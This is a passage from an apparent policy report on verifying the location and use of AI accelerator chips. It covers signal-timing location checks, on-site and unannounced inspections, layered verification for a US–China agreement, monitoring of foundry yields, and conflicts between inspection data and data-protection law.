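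### The physics of location checks

The time a signed reply takes limits how far away a chip can be. A reply that arrives after 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip no more than

300 × 0.79 / 2 ≈ 119 kilometres

from the server. At the speed of light in optical fibre, about two-thirds as fast, the limit shrinks to 79 kilometres, but a smuggler could beat that speed with a radio link. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and each millisecond of computing adds 150 kilometres to the limit.

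The 0.79 milliseconds comes from a field test by Alpay and Alpay on a rented B200, using 169 public measuring stations around the world. They discarded one station because it reported a reply faster than light could have made the trip, evidently because its registered position was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. For an older V100, which had no reliable station as close to it, 167 stations gave a result within 270 kilometres and again ruled out all 11. In an earlier test with only 30 stations, the timings for a machine in Sofia could not rule out Reykjavik.

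These tests show that distances measured over the ordinary internet are precise enough to tell most countries apart when the owner cooperates. They are weaker evidence about smugglers because the stations timed replies from the host computer, not from the accelerator. Alpay and Alpay link the two using the memory-timing pattern, but a full measurement of the chip takes about 2.5 seconds, too long to fit inside a reply of less than a millisecond. A host in Sofia could therefore pass on results from an accelerator somewhere else. A regulator would need the accelerator itself to sign the timed reply, and Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a basic version of this for the H100.

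A check can confirm that a chip is near an approved site but cannot prove that it is outside China, because the owner can always delay a reply. A regulator would register each chip at a site, put a server nearby and investigate any chip that failed to answer quickly enough. The servers need protection too, because an attacker who took over a server could falsify its timings.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. For two million chips, the servers would cost at most $6.25 per chip per year. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the cost as feasible but not trivial. CSET concludes that the best system would combine these checks with physical inspections to follow up leads, and that a trusted third party should run the servers to avoid conflicts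 of interest. It also warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

Satellite navigation would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Neighbouring machines could instead confirm regularly that they are still together, though a smuggler could still move the whole group. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this method as less intrusive because it does not reveal where the machines are.

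Network checks don't work while chips are crated for shipping. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. These devices help track chips in transit, but only in shipments that officials already suspect.

Location checks are moving into routine use. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By 1 December, Nvidia had announced its own requirement. Certain cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence,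 to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The people most likely to smuggle chips may not buy them through these companies, but the requirement should at least show how often honest customers trigger false alarms.

### On-site inspection

An inspection can reveal things that a signal cannot, such as empty racks. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the data centre first sends its licence, floor plan and list of serial numbers. The inspectors then visit, check a random sample of chips against the list, and photograph what they find.

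The sampling formula also applies here. If 5% of the chips on the list are missing, checking 59 serial numbers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site has 2,000 chips or 200,000. The inspectors have to choose the numbers themselves and see each chip in place.

Inspectors also have to make sure that the chips are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers filled the inspected site with non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. A replica would fail if the inspector asked it to sign a random number on the spot. Using attestation and inspection together covers the main weakness of each here, because the signature proves that the chip is genuine and the inspector can see that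 it is in the room.

Inspectors are much more likely to catch cheating if the site gets no warning. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for asking only for "periodic" audits, because a site that knows the date can prepare. Suppose a dishonest site can fool inspectors 90% of the time with two weeks' warning but only 20% of the time without any. One announced visit a year then has a 10% chance of catching it. If inspectors instead come unannounced, with a 10% chance of a visit each month, they have a 63% chance of catching the site within a year, while averaging only 1.2 visits. Random visits are harder to arrange abroad, because inspectors need visas and the host government's permission, and the site could learn of the visit through either.

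Inspections take a lot of labour. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would have enough resources even if Congress granted the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. They would let accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, points out that audits also suit data centres with no internet connection, where location checks cannot work.

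Inspecting a site by video costs less than travelling to it. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera to a rack chosen at random, or ask the employee to hold up a code. Fixed cameras can sign their recordings and be placed in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. But AI can now generate convincing live video, so remote inspection depends more on the security of the cameras.

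Inspectors could also have owners send chips in for checking. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Commerce Department pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 accelerators), so a few extra removals would cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but the deadline may be too generous. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, which leaves time to bring a smuggled chip back. The method would also be impractical for accelerators in sealed enclosures, since removing a chip would break the seal.

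### When rival states check each other

The United States and China might one day agree to limit how they train or use the most powerful AI systems. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would trust the other's chip makers, auditors or servers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks for this situation in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They designed each layer to detect violations on its own once it is complete.

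| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | A rival may not trust the designer or foundry |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Suitable devices do not yet exist, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use compared with the declared work | Results are imprecise and need trusted computers to analyse them |
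| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Signs of hidden sites or projects | Hard to show to other countries |

The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each one misses 30% of violations and they fail independently, all six miss the same violation only 0.07% of the time. But the three technical layers could fail together if one country secretly controls the factory that makes the equipment, and the three human layers could fail together if a project has a small and loyal staff. In the worst case, the six layers work like only two, which both miss the violation 9% of the time.

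Baker and colleagues expect that the human layers could start with little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several hardware problems:

- checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its circuit description
- developing openly tested designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper protection, and getting them into leading AI chips
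- designing and making network taps that both sides can trust
- designing and making suitable sensors for power use and similar signals
- building tamper-proof enclosures for servers.

Today's accelerators are a poor basis for the first layer. Experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that makers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack the chips. Nvidia's accelerators also have no part used only for security. A flaw in the circuits could mean replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

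The second and third layers avoid some of this by putting the checks in separate devices. A network tap does not have to run AI quickly, so its designers can keep it simple and publish its full design. Each country could take apart a random sample of the taps, using the same statistics as for chips, and could limit how much data each tap sends out. Laboratory imaging is also more practical for simple devices, because they can be made with older manufacturing processes, for which the 2023 study had its best results.

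A rival would need to know how often the sensors mistake ordinary work for forbidden training, but Ansari found no published study that measured false alarms when detecting AI training from power use. Software has identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there. Allowing this would be a large political concession, but it would not have to wait for new chips. Ansari argues that no hardware can resist every attack by a state, so treaty hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, in which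 tampering leaves evidence.

### Monitoring the foundries

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a secret one. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and failed to detect its clandestine weapons programme. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and inspectors who count the chips there can later check whether any are missing.

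The inspectors would count the wafers (silicon discs on which foundries make chips) that enter and leave the plant, record each working chip's identity, and follow the chips through packaging to a registered data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the locations and owners of random samples until the chips are destroyed. An agreement between the United States and China would need such monitoring at both TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes chips for Huawei.

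The weak point is yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A foundry can record every wafer and still hide chips by understating its yield. For example, if it processes 30,000 wafers a year and gets 60 working accelerators from each, but tells inspectors that it gets 55, it can hide 150,000 accelerators a year, enough for a very large training cluster. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the chips being tested and the faulty ones being destroyed. Yield is also among the commercial figures that foundries guard most closely, because it reveals their costs and technical progress to competitors.

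Counting at the factory also leaves out chips that already exist. Both countries would have to declare their current stocks, and each would have to use sales records and intelligence to judge whether the other's declaration was complete.

### Secrets, surveillance and data laws

Almost every check in this field becomes more reliable when the inspector sees more, but the inspected party fears giving that access. Brundage and co-authors earlier raised concerns about surveillance, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could expose trade secrets or help governments suppress legitimate activities.

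Some checks reveal very little. A timed reply gives only a rough location, and an attestation can be limited to the firmware. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer still argues that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and burden trusted American companies, and that better vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers would be preferable. These measures also reduce privacy, because companies must hand over information about owners and customers. They mostly take effect before the sale, while location checks continue afterwards.

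Checking what a chip computes is much more intrusive, because the evidence may include the code, data and weights of an unreleased model. The chip could record only fingerprints of its work while the owner keeps the originals. An inspector can later ask for a few originals to test, and use the fingerprints to check whether the owner has changed them. This limits what the inspector holds, but the owner must keep the originals for as long as an inspector might ask for them, and a court might then demand them too. An agreement should set a date after which the owner can delete them.

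Baker and colleagues suggest testing the originals on a small cluster of computers that the two sides guard jointly. The inspecting country supplies and protects the machines, so it can trust the result. The inspected country controls the surrounding room, searches people as they leave and limits what information goes out. The final report might show only whether the declared work matched. Nuclear inspections divide control in a similar way, with host-country escorts accompanying the inspectors.

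Laws on where data may go are another obstacle, even to ordinary export checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors upload geotagged photographs and inventory records to an American government database. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and other countries restrict the export of personal or sensitive data. A data-centre owner could therefore have to break either the terms of an American licence or local law.

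Regulators can avoid much of this conflict by collecting less data. A location check needs only the chip's identity, the time of the reply and the server's position. For inspections, an auditor accredited in both countries could keep the photographs and inventories in the host country and send abroad only the number of chips checked and any discrepancies. The foreign government would have to trust the auditor more, but it could send its own staff to examine the full records on site whenever the numbers looked wrong.
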